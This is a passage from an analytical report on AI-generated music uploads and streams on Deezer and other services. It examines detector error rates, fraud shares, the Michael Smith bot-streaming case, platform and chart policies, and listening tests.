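These results have little bearing on Deezer's upload counts, because distributors send Deezer complete, good-quality files. They matter more to organisations that track music on television to work out royalties, which can't assume that a detector proven on streaming files will also work on television audio.

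The researchers also found some evidence that detectors go out of date. They ran their five detectors, all trained on Suno v3.5 or similar material, on tracks released between 2021 and 2026 by artists with many flagged songs. The scores were low until Suno v3.5 came out in 2024, then rose, and later fell. The fall is consistent with these artists switching to newer versions of Suno that the detectors weren't trained on.

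### Songs that mix human and AI parts

Deezer's count is meant to cover only fully AI-generated tracks, but detecting traces of a decoder somewhere in a song doesn't necessarily show that the whole song came from one.

In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Deezer researchers Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 150 songs for which they had separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. They passed one or both parts through Encodec, mixed them again and ran the published detector on the mixes. With both parts at their original volume, the detector flagged 99% of songs with human vocals and AI accompaniment, but only 55% of those with AI vocals and human accompaniment. This is probably because drums and other percussion fill the high frequencies where the detector looks for peaks, while vocals contribute less there and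 stop between phrases.

If Deezer's own tool behaves similarly, it will probably count a song with a singer's own voice over a Suno backing track among the 90,000 "fully AI-generated" songs. It would also miss about half of the songs in which a band adds a generated voice to its own playing. The upload count would include some partly human songs and leave out some partly AI songs, and Deezer hasn't published estimates for either group.

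Rigaud and colleagues found that splitting a song into vocals and accompaniment with separation software and testing each part works badly, because the separation spreads the traces of AI generation across both parts. In songs with real vocals and AI accompaniment, the detector flagged the real vocals 94.7% of the time after separation. They got better results by combining the detector's score for the full mix with an estimate of how loud each part is at a given moment, but generated vocals remained the harder case.

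In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a song is AI. They made 21,212 mixes from 240 songs by replacing different combinations of instruments with versions that had passed through Encodec. They defined the AI share as the replaced instruments' share of the total sound energy. A standard detector typically gave a score of about 0.05 when that share was below half and about 0.97 when it was above 90%, so a score of 0.10 doesn't mean that a song is 10% AI. A network they trained to estimate the share directly was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

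Both groups found vocals hard to detect, but they got different results for songs that were only partly AI. Rigaud's detector flagged nearly all songs with AI accompaniment, even when the accompaniment was quiet, whereas Garcia de la Cruz's usually gave low scores until AI sound made up more than half of the energy. The groups used different types of detector and different Encodec settings, so the result probably depends on the detector. Both also used human performances passed through a decoder instead of real generator output, and neither tested the effect of professional mastering.

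### What Deezer's error rates mean for a day's uploads

If Deezer receives 90,000 AI-generated and 90,000 human-made tracks in a day, roughly the recent numbers, then at its stated error rates it misses 180 AI tracks (90,000 × 0.002) and wrongly flags fewer than 9 human-made ones (90,000 × 0.0001). These errors are too small to visibly change its count of AI uploads.

The number of missed tracks grows quickly if some songs come from generators that the detector doesn't know. Let u be the share of AI tracks from such generators and m the share of those that the detector misses. The number missed per day is then

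90,000 × [(1 − u) × 0.002 + u × m].

The table uses three values of m from the MUSEBENCH test, for AudioLDM2, Udio and Lyria RealTime when the detector hadn't trained on them. Deezer's tool may do better, so these are illustrations, not estimates.

| Share of AI tracks from unfamiliar generators | Missed per day if m = 15.9% | Missed per day if m = 61.3% | Missed per day if m = 97.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
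| None | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 5% | about 890 | about 2,930 | about 4,550 |
| 20% | about 3,010 | about 11,180 | about 17,660 |

Deezer's figure of 90,000 AI tracks a day counts only the tracks it flags, so any it misses would add to the total. If 20% of AI tracks came from generators unfamiliar to the detector, and it missed 61.3% of those but caught all the rest, it would catch about 88% of AI tracks. The true number of AI uploads would then be close to 103,000 a day.

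A share as high as 20% seems unlikely normally, because most AI songs appear to come from Suno, which Deezer's tool covers. The bigger risk is a new Suno version with a different decoder, which could suddenly make most AI uploads unfamiliar to the tool. Deezer can generate training examples as soon as a new version is public, so the gap might last only days or weeks.

A large, lasting gap in detection would probably also have shown up in Deezer's own figures, because missed AI tracks would have raised the number of unflagged uploads, and that number held steady. But the figures are rounded, so they wouldn't show it if the detector consistently missed a few thousand tracks a day.

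False positives are a smaller problem for the count. Even if Deezer wrongly flagged 5.6% of human-made tracks, the published method's error rate on older human music, that would be about 5,000 of 90,000 tracks a day, and the great majority of its flags would still be right.

Deezer could wrongly flag just under 9 human-made tracks a day, or almost 3,300 a year. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false flag can cause irreparable harm to an artist's income and reputation, and recommend that a person review the evidence before a service acts on it.

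Deezer says tagging whole albums reduces errors further. This should help catch AI tracks the detector misses, but it could also cause more human-made tracks to be wrongly tagged. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks and the errors are independent, about 1 in 1,000 human-made ten-track albums will contain a flagged track and so get the tag.

### Nobody has published an outside audit

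Deezer reports "successful tests" of its tool with Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, but it cites no published results from them and no independent audit. On its sales page, *Detect AI music*, Deezer repeats the claim of a false positive rate below 0.01%. It doesn't say there or in its July release how many tracks it tested, which generators they came from or whether anyone had edited them.

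Only a very large test can establish such a low false positive rate. In a test by Rigaud and colleagues, the published method produced no false positives on roughly 7,500 complete human-made tracks, 30% of a collection of about 25,000. By a standard statistical rule, zero errors in 7,500 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 2,500. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human-made tracks with no errors.

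Deezer's claim is still plausible. In the same study, the false positive rate fell as the clips got longer, from 2.0% for one second to 0.08% for five seconds and 0.025% for ten, and Deezer can analyze whole songs. It also has a huge catalogue of music from before song generators existed. Any flag on that music would be a mistake, so Deezer could easily run a test large enough to check its claim.

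The claim about missed tracks is harder to confirm, even for Deezer. Deezer can generate songs with Suno or Udio and count how many the tool catches, but it doesn't have a complete list of the generators uploaders use or the edits they make. A miss rate of 2 in 1,000 is therefore best read as a result for known generators. An outside auditor could test the tool more broadly by submitting songs of known origin, including some from generators and versions Deezer hadn't seen.

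## Streaming records: how often AI songs are played and how much of it is fraud

Fully AI-generated tracks make up about half of new uploads to Deezer but only 1% to 3% of streams, and most of those streams are fraudulent. Real listening to AI songs was therefore probably below 1% of all streams on Deezer in 2025, and Apple reports a similarly low figure. Fraudsters value AI songs because they need many tracks to spread their fake plays over, but most of the fraud Deezer detects involves other music.

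### Deezer's figures for 2025

According to Deezer, up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. The company added in January 2026 that the 85% varied "depending on the month", so it is the figure for the worst month and the average for the year must be lower. In April, Deezer said that a majority of AI streams were fraudulent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). In July, Deezer repeated the 85% and 8% figures without mentioning the monthly variation.

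The table shows what these figures imply. Two rows use Deezer's peak fraud rate of 85%. The other two assume 60%, because Deezer hasn't published figures for months with less fraud.

| AI share of all streams | Fraudulent share of AI streams | Genuine AI plays as a share of all streams | Fraudulent AI plays as a share of all streams | AI tracks' share of all detected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
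| 1% | 85% | 0.15% | 0.85% | 11% |
| 3% | 85% | 0.45% | 2.55% | 32% |
| 1% | 60% (assumed) | 0.40% | 0.60% | 8% |
| 3% | 60% (assumed) | 1.20% | 1.80% | 23% |

At the peak rate, genuine plays of AI songs were between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, and AI tracks accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of all detected fraud. At least two thirds of the fraud used tracks that Deezer had not flagged as AI. A play of an AI track is far more likely to be fake than a play of other music, but other music gets so many more plays that its fraud rate of 6% or 7% produces more fake plays in total. Some of the unflagged tracks may be AI songs that the detector missed.

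These are rough estimates, since they combine a monthly peak with a yearly figure. They also cover only the fraud that Deezer catches. Deezer doesn't explain in either release how it identifies fraudulent plays or how often it gets this wrong. If it examines AI tracks more closely than other music, that accounts for part of the gap between 85% and 8%.

The gap between AI songs' share of uploads (half) and their share of streams (1% to 3%) is also less striking than it looks, because all new songs compete with the existing catalogue, including decades of hits. Many new human-made songs presumably get few plays too. A fairer test would compare genuine plays of AI and human-made tracks that arrived in the same month. Deezer has the data for this comparison but doesn't include it in either release.

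Deezer's figures make it hard to tell whether listening to AI songs is growing. The company put them at 1% to 3% of listening in both January and July 2026, a range wide enough that their share could have tripled between the two dates. Daily AI uploads rose from about 60,000 to 90,000 over the same period.

### A royalty example

Suppose a service has 100 million streams in a month and a royalty pool of €700,000, so each stream earns €0.007. If AI tracks account for 2% of streams, those two million streams earn €14,000 when the service pays for all of them. If it excludes the fraudulent 85%, the remaining 300,000 AI streams earn about €2,100. The difference goes to other music, whose income rises from €686,000 to about €697,900.

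In the same example, most of the fraud involves tracks that aren't AI-generated. If 8% of all streams are fraudulent, a service that caught none of them would pay fraudsters €56,000, of which €11,900 would be for AI tracks and €44,100 for everything else. Removing every AI track would stop only about a fifth of the fraudulent payments, even if the fraudsters didn't switch to other music.

The example ignores that services calculate royalties for recordings and compositions separately, that no service catches all fraud, and that Deezer gives some streams more weight than others. According to AI Musicpreneur's *Deezer detects 60000 AI tracks daily licensing detection tool*, Deezer counts streams double for artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners, and pays nothing for functional audio such as white noise. Many AI acts would miss the threshold. In the extreme case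 where every human-made stream counted double and no AI stream did, the genuine AI plays would earn about €1,070 instead of €2,100. The real reduction would be smaller, because many human artists miss the threshold too.

The €2,100 is arguably more relevant to the record labels' lawsuits than the €14,000, because it is what AI songs earn by attracting listeners. It is 0.3% of the pool. The labels can also cite fraud, but that money goes to people running bots, who could run them on human-made songs too.

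### The Michael Smith case

The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes in detail how Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected royalties on fake plays from 2017 to 2024.

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and used them to open accounts under invented names on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify, YouTube Music and other services. He paid people to do the data entry and usually chose family plans, which cost less per user. Software on rented cloud computers made the accounts play his songs continuously, and virtual private networks hid that the accounts all belonged to one operation. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

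In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a calculation of what this could earn. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day:

52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day.

Each bot played one song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. At an estimated half a cent per play, the total for all the bots came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

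Smith's own catalogue was too small to spread these plays over without attracting attention. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote to a partner in 2019. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

In 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company. Under a February 2019 contract, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue. Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotes", and artist names, such as "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 he was reporting income of about $110,000 a month and asking for another 10,000 songs so he could spread the plays across more tracks.

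A billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would mean at least 10,000 plays per song, not the couple that prosecutors wrote. That high count per song helps explain why Smith later acquired hundreds of thousands of songs. His bots generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread evenly over, say, 300,000 songs, that is about 270 plays each.

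Smith's songs had more than 80 million plays on YouTube Music in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's albums, according to the Korean news report *AI로 음악 만들고 재생은 봇으로...100억대 스트리밍 사기 美 남성 징역형* (정, 2026), which cites the Justice Department. The Swift figure looks too low for a month of worldwide listening, so it may cover only some of the service's plays.

Several companies noticed the fraud but did not end it. A distributor warned Smith in March 2018 and told him that October that it planned to remove his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects streaming royalties for songwriters in the US, stopped paying him. Smith denied the fraud each time, and his representatives assured the collective that people had written his songs. The operation continued for six years after the first warning,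 so the true amount of fraud on any service may be well above what that service detects.

The indictment had three counts: conspiracy to commit wire fraud, wire fraud, and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Smith pleaded guilty to the first count on 19 March 2026. It carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He also received two years of supervised release, according to *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026).

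Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Smith collected more than $10 million in royalties. In February 2024, Smith boasted of $12 million in royalties and over four billion streams since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per stream. When he pleaded guilty, he agreed to give up just over $8 million.

*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years. The defence argued that the scheme had no real effect on any artist or songwriter. But because royalties are paid from a shared pool, the $8 million came largely out of other people's royalties, though the loss was spread so thinly that no single musician is likely to have noticed it.

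Smith started his fraud without AI songs and began using them years before Suno released its generator. His case fits Deezer's finding that fraud doesn't depend on AI. It also shows why AI is so useful to fraudsters. Smith needed a business partner to get thousands of songs, but today he would need only a subscription to a song generator.

### Is fraud the main reason for uploading AI songs?

Deezer says it is "evident" that people upload fully AI-generated tracks primarily to commit fraud. Some news reports repeat this as fact, including The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), whose headline also says that most of this music is fraud. But the 85% fraud figure is a share of streams, and the share of tracks or uploaders involved in fraud could be very different.

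Suppose 999 hobbyists upload one AI song each, and friends play each song 15 times. One fraudster uploads 100 songs, and bots play each of them 850 times. About 85% of the plays are then fraudulent, but the fraudster accounts for only 9% of the tracks and 0.1% of the uploaders.

Smith's case also makes it plausible that a small number of people supply these songs. At the top rate in his contract, 10,000 songs a month, about 270 people could supply all 90,000 AI songs that Deezer receives each day.

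Most AI tracks on Deezer get no plays at all, which is only weak evidence about whether fraudsters or hobbyists uploaded them. Hobbyists' songs would often go unplayed, but so could a fraudster's, because a fraudster may put songs on many services and run bots on only some of them. The indictment names four services as examples of Smith's targets, and Deezer isn't among them. A similar scheme today could leave thousands of unplayed tracks on Deezer while earning money elsewhere.

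Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations also raises the fraudulent share of AI streams. It reduces genuine listening but doesn't stop bots, because their operators choose what they play. For example, if 85 of 100 AI streams are fraudulent and recommendations would triple the genuine ones from 15 to 45, allowing recommendations would lower the fraudulent share to 65% (85 of 130) with the same amount of fraud.

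Not all dishonest uploaders depend on bots. The law firm Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) also lists impersonation and misleading artist pages among the tactics of bulk uploaders. Someone who puts an AI song under a famous singer's name may attract real listeners, and a service looking for bots could count those listeners' plays as genuine. Conversely, some musicians buy fake plays to look popular and care little about the royalties.

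Deezer is probably right that fraudsters upload a large share of these tracks, but it hasn't shown that they upload most. A better measure would be the share of AI tracks that come from accounts with fraudulent plays on any service. Distributors such as DistroKid are best placed to calculate this, because they know which account uploaded each track and what the track earned.

### Listening on Apple Music

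Deezer attributes AI songs' low share of listening to its policy of leaving them out of recommendations and editorial playlists. If that is the main reason, AI songs should have a larger share on services without such a policy.

The best available comparison is Apple Music, which had taken a lighter approach based on labels, according to The Next Web. In April 2026 Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said that more than a third of the tracks it received were "100% AI" but made up less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. In an open letter on 20 May, Apple put AI music at "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*.

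Apple's figure is lower than Deezer's 1% to 3%, but the two may not measure the same thing. If Apple removed fraudulent plays before calculating its share, its figure should be compared with genuine plays of AI songs on Deezer, which were 0.15% to 0.45% of streams at the peak fraud rate and perhaps somewhat more in other months. The two services would then be close. If Apple's figure includes fraudulent plays, genuine listening there is even lower.

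Either way, there is little sign that Deezer's policy is holding back a large audience for AI songs. The evidence is only moderate, because Apple's editors may avoid AI songs without a formal rule, and automatic recommendations tend to favour music that people already play. Differences between the two services' users could matter too.

Schusser's other number is a useful check on Deezer's upload counts because Apple developed its own detection technology. Apple's figure for April 2026, more than a third, is not far from the 44% that Deezer reported the same month. The difference could come from the detectors, the tracks each service receives or how loosely Schusser was speaking. A single figure can't confirm the growth Deezer reports, but this one makes it unlikely that the high AI share is an error specific to Deezer's detector.

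Comparisons like this may soon become harder. The Ankler reports that Spotify has said it will label AI artists and keep them out of recommendations.

### AI songs in imported playlists

Wendel reported that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer in October 2026 brought playlists with at least one fully AI-generated track.

This sounds hard to reconcile with AI songs making up well under 1% of genuine plays, but the two figures fit together easily. Suppose 0.3% of all the songs people save are AI-generated and every saved song has the same chance of being one. The chance that a collection of n songs contains at least one AI song is then

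1 − 0.997ⁿ.

This reaches 57% at about 280 songs, which is not a large collection for someone who has used a streaming service for years. AI songs probably cluster in some people's playlists, so the typical collection would have to be larger, or the AI share higher, to reach 57%. False positives also add to the 57%.

The finding is still good evidence that AI songs reach many real people. Bot operators have little reason to move their playlists to Deezer, so most of these tracks were presumably in real listeners' collections. But having one AI song in a playlist doesn't mean someone likes AI music, knows the song is AI-generated or has played it more than once. People who switch services may also differ from those who stay.

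Wendel compares the 57% with a survey in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. If the new subscribers were typical of the people surveyed, at least 31% of users would have an AI song while believing they had none (74 + 57 − 100). But Deezer didn't ask the new subscribers what they believed, so it doesn't know how many were mistaken.

### AI acts with audiences of their own

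A few AI acts have entered Billboard's charts, the main US music rankings. Michigan Public names two that are open about using AI, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust. Monet is an avatar created by Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a Mississippi poet who writes the words and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs, so the recordings count as fully AI-generated.

Monet signed a multimillion-dollar record deal with Hallwood Media in fall 2025. At half a cent per play, the rate Smith used in his 2017 estimate, earning back even $2 million would take 400 million plays. Hallwood must therefore have expected a very large audience or substantial income from other sources. The deal is better evidence of what Hallwood thought Monet was worth than of how many people listen.

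AI songs can have a low overall share of streams and still include a few real hits. In the royalty example, the 300,000 genuine AI plays could come from 30,000 songs with ten plays each or from two songs with 150,000 each. Other musicians lose the same amount in royalties either way, but the two songs might compete for chart places and record deals, while most of the 30,000 would reach hardly anyone beyond their makers' friends.

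## What streaming services and charts do with AI songs

Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music and Spotify allow fully AI-generated songs, while Bandcamp bans them. The services that allow them differ in whether they label the songs, recommend them and pay royalties on them. There is no good evidence that any of these rules has reduced uploads. On Deezer, which has stricter rules than most, the number of AI tracks arriving each day grew about ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026.

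### Deezer's measures

When Deezer announced its detector on 24 January 2025, it planned to exclude AI songs from recommendations but had not yet done so, according to Music Business Worldwide. The exclusion was in force by 20 June 2025, when Deezer also began tagging albums that contain AI tracks (Deezer, 2025). One passage in the company's July 2026 release mistakenly dates the tags to June 2026, but the release's notes give the correct year.

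Deezer excludes AI songs from automatic recommendations and from the playlists its editors compile. The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) describes a fraud in which people upload thousands of AI songs, hoping to trigger recommendations. The exclusion prevents these songs from reaching real listeners that way. Deezer relies on withholding royalties to combat streaming by bots.

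In July 2026 Deezer said it would also take down AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. The six-month rule could remove far more tracks, but it protects almost no royalties because unplayed tracks earn nothing. Deezer already refuses to pay for the fake plays it catches, so taking down fraud-linked tracks protects royalties only from fake plays it would otherwise have missed.

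The six-month rule is also easy to evade, because one play is enough to keep a track from being removed. At the rate Michael Smith planned for his bots in 2017, a fraudster could play each of 300,000 songs once in less than half a day. A single play per song would be hard to distinguish from ordinary listening. The rule will probably remove mostly songs that their uploaders have forgotten.

It is unclear how far Deezer has got with the removals. In its July release, Deezer announced them but also listed removing content as a possible future step, and Wendel repeated that wording in October. The same wording had appeared in a June release, so Deezer may not have updated it. Deezer did not say in October how many tracks it had removed.

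The newest measure is the switch for hiding AI music, which Deezer promised to introduce worldwide before the end of 2026. It had apparently not launched by the first week of December. The switch will remove AI tracks, AI albums and "the related artists" from search results. Wendel mentions only search, so AI songs may still appear in other users' playlists.

Hiding whole artists makes the detector's mistakes more harmful. Deezer says the detector wrongly flags at most one human-made track in 10,000. At that rate, a musician with 100 recordings has about a 1% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. Wendel doesn't say how many tracks must be flagged before an artist is hidden from the results.

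### Other companies that use Deezer's detector

Deezer put its detector on sale on 29 January 2026, offering it to other streaming services, distributors and organisations that collect royalties. The Star reported that Sacem had licensed it. In its later press releases, Deezer mentions only tests with Sacem, so it isn't clear whether Sacem uses the tool to decide whom to pay. Deezer says Billboard uses the detector to identify AI-generated songs on its charts.

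The free playlist checker that Deezer launched in June 2026 works with 20 streaming services, so listeners can find AI songs on services that don't label them. The checker is also good advertising for the paid version.

If many companies shared one detector, smaller ones wouldn't have to pay to build their own, and distributors would have a single standard to meet. But if the detector wrongly flagged a song as AI-generated, the musician could lose recommendations on one service, royalties on another and a place in a chart. Asking a second company to check the song would be pointless if it used the same detector.

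### How the other services differ

The table gives each service's main rule. All five rules cover fully AI-generated songs. Bandcamp's goes further, and Apple's and Spotify's also cover partial uses of AI.

| Service | Main rule | Introduced | How the service identifies AI songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Tags them and doesn't recommend them | By June 2025 | Its own detector |
| Spotify | Shows AI use in song credits and removes spam | Announced September 2025 | Declarations by labels and distributors |
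| Bandcamp | Bans them | January 2026 | Users' reports and its own review |
| Apple Music | Asks for AI use to be declared | March 2026 | Declarations by labels and distributors, plus its own detection technology |
| Tidal | Pays them no royalties | 15 July 2026 | Detection by an outside partner |

Bandcamp bans music made wholly or in substantial part with AI. A ban suits Bandcamp better than it would suit Deezer because Bandcamp's customers buy music from particular artists, often to support them. Bandcamp has no shared royalty pool for AI songs to dilute, but the songs can mislead buyers about who gets their money. The drawback is that "in substantial part" can exclude a musician who sings over a generated backing track, and neither listeners nor detectors are good at judging how much of a song is AI.

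Tidal announced on 29 June 2026 that wholly AI-generated songs can stay on the service but will earn no royalties, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. Their makers also can't sell them directly to fans through Tidal. The rule removes the financial reason for uploading these songs. It probably has little effect on other musicians' income, because if Tidal's listeners resemble Deezer's, genuine plays of AI songs would account for well under 1% of the royalty pool.

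Tidal defines a wholly AI-generated song as one in which generative AI made every component. This definition is hard to apply to acts such as Xania Monet, whose creator writes the lyrics and uses Suno to generate the vocals and music. If lyrics count as a component, her songs aren't wholly AI-generated and should earn royalties. But software that analyses only the sound can't determine who wrote the words, so it would presumably flag them as wholly AI-generated. Tidal also acknowledges a debate about whether songs from licensed generators should earn royalties, but for now its rule makes no exception for them.

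Apple Music and Spotify rely more on disclosure. Its main advantage is that a musician can declare a generated string section or a cloned backing vocal. A detector might miss such a part or classify the whole song as AI-generated. Disclosure also lets services inform listeners without penalising artists for using AI tools.

In July 2026, the recording industry proposed two common, voluntary labels, a black block reading "AI" for fully generated songs and a white one reading "ai" for songs made with some AI help (Kreps, 2026, *Record Industry Proposes Adding Labels to AI-Generated Music*). The backers include the Recording Industry Association of America, the actors' and performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the organisation behind the Grammys.

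Voluntary labels work less well as the penalties for applying them increase. An uploader who declares a Suno song as AI-generated gives up royalties on Tidal and, under the proposed chart rules, any chance of a chart place, but can keep both by declaring nothing unless a detector identifies the song. Fraudsters have no reason to be honest even without penalties. Services that attach penalties to the label therefore need detectors as well. Apple could check how honest uploaders are by comparing their declarations with what its own technology finds.

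In September 2025, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months. News reports often cite this number in stories about AI music, but it can include human-made recordings, because Spotify's definition of spam also covers duplicates, mass uploads, tracks with misleading titles meant to manipulate search results, and very short tracks meant to collect extra royalties.

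The total of 75 million also suggests that most of the tracks Spotify removed were not new AI songs. Spotify removed an average of about 205,000 tracks a day, while Deezer received between 100,000 and 147,000 a day in 2025, of which at most a third were AI tracks. Unless Spotify receives several times as much new music as Deezer, many of the removed tracks must have been older tracks or other kinds of spam.

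Spotify has continued to carry unlabelled AI songs. On 28 June 2026, The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, released a cover of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You" on Spotify and Tidal. 404 Media found that neither service labelled it as AI. Spotify plans to label AI artists and stop recommending them, which would bring it closer to Deezer's approach.

Deezer's tags inform listeners, and a mistaken tag does limited damage. But unlike a ban, tagging leaves the songs on the service, where they still earn royalties from genuine plays. How much that matters depends on how many people seek out these songs.

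### Chart rules

Appearing on a chart brings a song publicity, and some charts are easy to enter. In 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. A song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). At around a dollar per download, someone could buy a place for about $1,000, so the song's success is weak evidence of how many people liked it.

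In late July 2026 Universal, Sony, Warner and several smaller companies proposed common rules for charts worldwide. Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, lists three conditions for any recording made with generative AI:

1. The AI tool must be authorised and properly licensed.
2. People must have made a substantial part of the recording.
3. Nobody may have used fake streams or other fraud to promote it.

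IFPI, the international body for the recording industry, said it would apply these principles to its own charts and those of its national groups. Songs with the industry's "AI-Generated" label would automatically be ineligible.

A recording has to meet all three conditions. A fully generated song fails the second even if it comes from a licensed generator. If a band plays nearly everything itself but adds a choir from an unlicensed generator, the recording fails the first.

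The first condition is also awkward while the lawsuits continue. If every major label has to approve a tool, Universal and Sony can keep Suno songs off the charts before a court rules on whether the training was legal. If one label's approval is enough, Suno may already qualify through its settlement with Warner. Neither Houghton nor ArtistDirect reports who would decide.

In January 2026, IFPI's Swedish branch excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min", by the virtual artist Jacub, from Sweden's official chart because it considered the song mainly AI-generated. The song had topped Spotify's ranking for Sweden. Its makers objected that experienced songwriters and producers had led the work and used AI as a tool.

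As the Swedish case shows, a chart that leaves out a song many people are playing no longer measures what people play. The companies proposing such rules also own many of the recordings that compete for chart places. Still, exclusion from a chart is a milder penalty than removal from a streaming service, because the song stays available and keeps earning money. Errors are also easier to avoid, because a chart has perhaps one or two hundred entries and people can review every flagged song. That is impossible for the roughly 180,000 tracks that reach Deezer in a day.

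### The DistroKid takedowns

Removal does the most harm when the wrong song is taken down. Houghton (2026) reports in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* that, in the weeks before 12 October 2026, a growing number of musicians said DistroKid had taken their music off streaming services. The musician McGwire lost six songs. He says the reason given for one was an uncleared sample, but the song he had supposedly sampled came out two years after his own.

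Another of the six was a cover that McGwire says he had licensed, and a third used a backing track he had bought, according to 中央社's *真人寫的歌也被下架？* (2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on reporting by The Verge. Josh Sahunta, a musician in Nashville, had his royalties frozen without being told what he had supposedly copied, according to ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026). Other musicians said they had lost original acoustic recordings and century-old recordings that are out of copyright.

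There is no evidence that these cases were mistakes by an AI detector. DistroKid says it removed "a very small number" of recordings in response to claims by Universal, which is suing it. Houghton blames "aggressive automated sweeps", which seems to be a guess. Most of the details come from the musicians, and some of the removals may turn out to be justified.

The cases are still relevant to AI songs because they show what can go wrong when a company removes music without warning or a working appeal. Houghton writes that many of the notices named only Universal as the complainant and gave no way to dispute the claim. A musician wrongly flagged by a detector would also need an explanation and a chance to respond, for instance by sending in the separate recordings of each instrument.

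DistroKid also has a strong financial incentive to remove too many songs. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and Boles reports that the exhibits to Universal's complaint list 1,000 recordings, so the theoretical maximum is $150 million. Wrongly removing a song may cost DistroKid one customer's subscription. If labels or courts also held distributors responsible for AI songs, distributors would have a similar reason to treat every doubtful detector result as proof. King (*Human Enough?*, 2026) warns that platforms can already treat detector scores as final, which harms independent artists.

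### Whether the rules have reduced uploads

Figures in Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026) show that Deezer's daily count of AI tracks kept rising after it began tagging them and stopped recommending them. These measures may have slowed the growth, but there is no comparable service without them to check this against. The latest count is from June 2026, before Deezer announced the removals, so it can't show whether they had any effect.

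One service's rules probably won't much change the total number of AI songs uploaded, because uploaders send each song to many services at once. If Deezer or Tidal pays nothing for AI songs, the uploader loses only the income from that service and saves nothing by leaving it out. Uploaders also may not know each service's rules.

Deezer's measures don't seem to have deterred bot operators either. In June 2025, the company said that AI songs made up about 0.5% of streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. At the highest fraud rates Deezer reported, fraudulent plays of AI songs rose from 0.35% of all streams in June 2025 to at least 0.85% in the figures it gave in January 2026, even though it refused to pay for the fraudulent plays it caught. At the same rates, genuine plays of AI songs started at 0.15% of all streams and may have tripled or not grown at all.

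Rules at the distributors would be more likely to reduce uploads, because distributors could charge for each track instead of charging a flat fee. Smith's supplier agreed to provide up to 10,000 songs a month, which would cost $10,000 to upload at $1 per track. Smith earned about 0.3 cents per stream, so each song would need more than 300 paid plays to cover its fee. Most hobbyists could afford a dollar for an occasional song, but the fee would also affect human musicians who release a lot of music and earn little from it.

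## Listening tests and opinion surveys

In blind tests, people often can't tell AI songs from human-made ones, and sometimes prefer the AI songs. The best-known result, that 97% of people can't tell the difference, comes from a test with only three songs and a strict pass mark. In surveys, most people want AI music labelled and think it threatens musicians' livelihoods, but fewer than half of streaming users want to filter it out.

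### The 97% result

Deezer commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries. It ran the survey online from 6 to 10 October 2025. Participants first listened to three tracks and judged whether each was fully AI-generated, and 97% of them "failed", as Wendel put it. All three were rock. Two came from AI software and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

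*97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, O'Brien's article for The Verge, reports that participants passed the listening test only if they judged all three tracks correctly, so the 97% who failed included people who got two right. The Independent instead wrote that 97% had failed to pick the human-made song, which someone guessing at random would pick a third of the time. O'Brien's account is probably the accurate one, because Deezer supplied the tracks for O'Brien to repeat the test.

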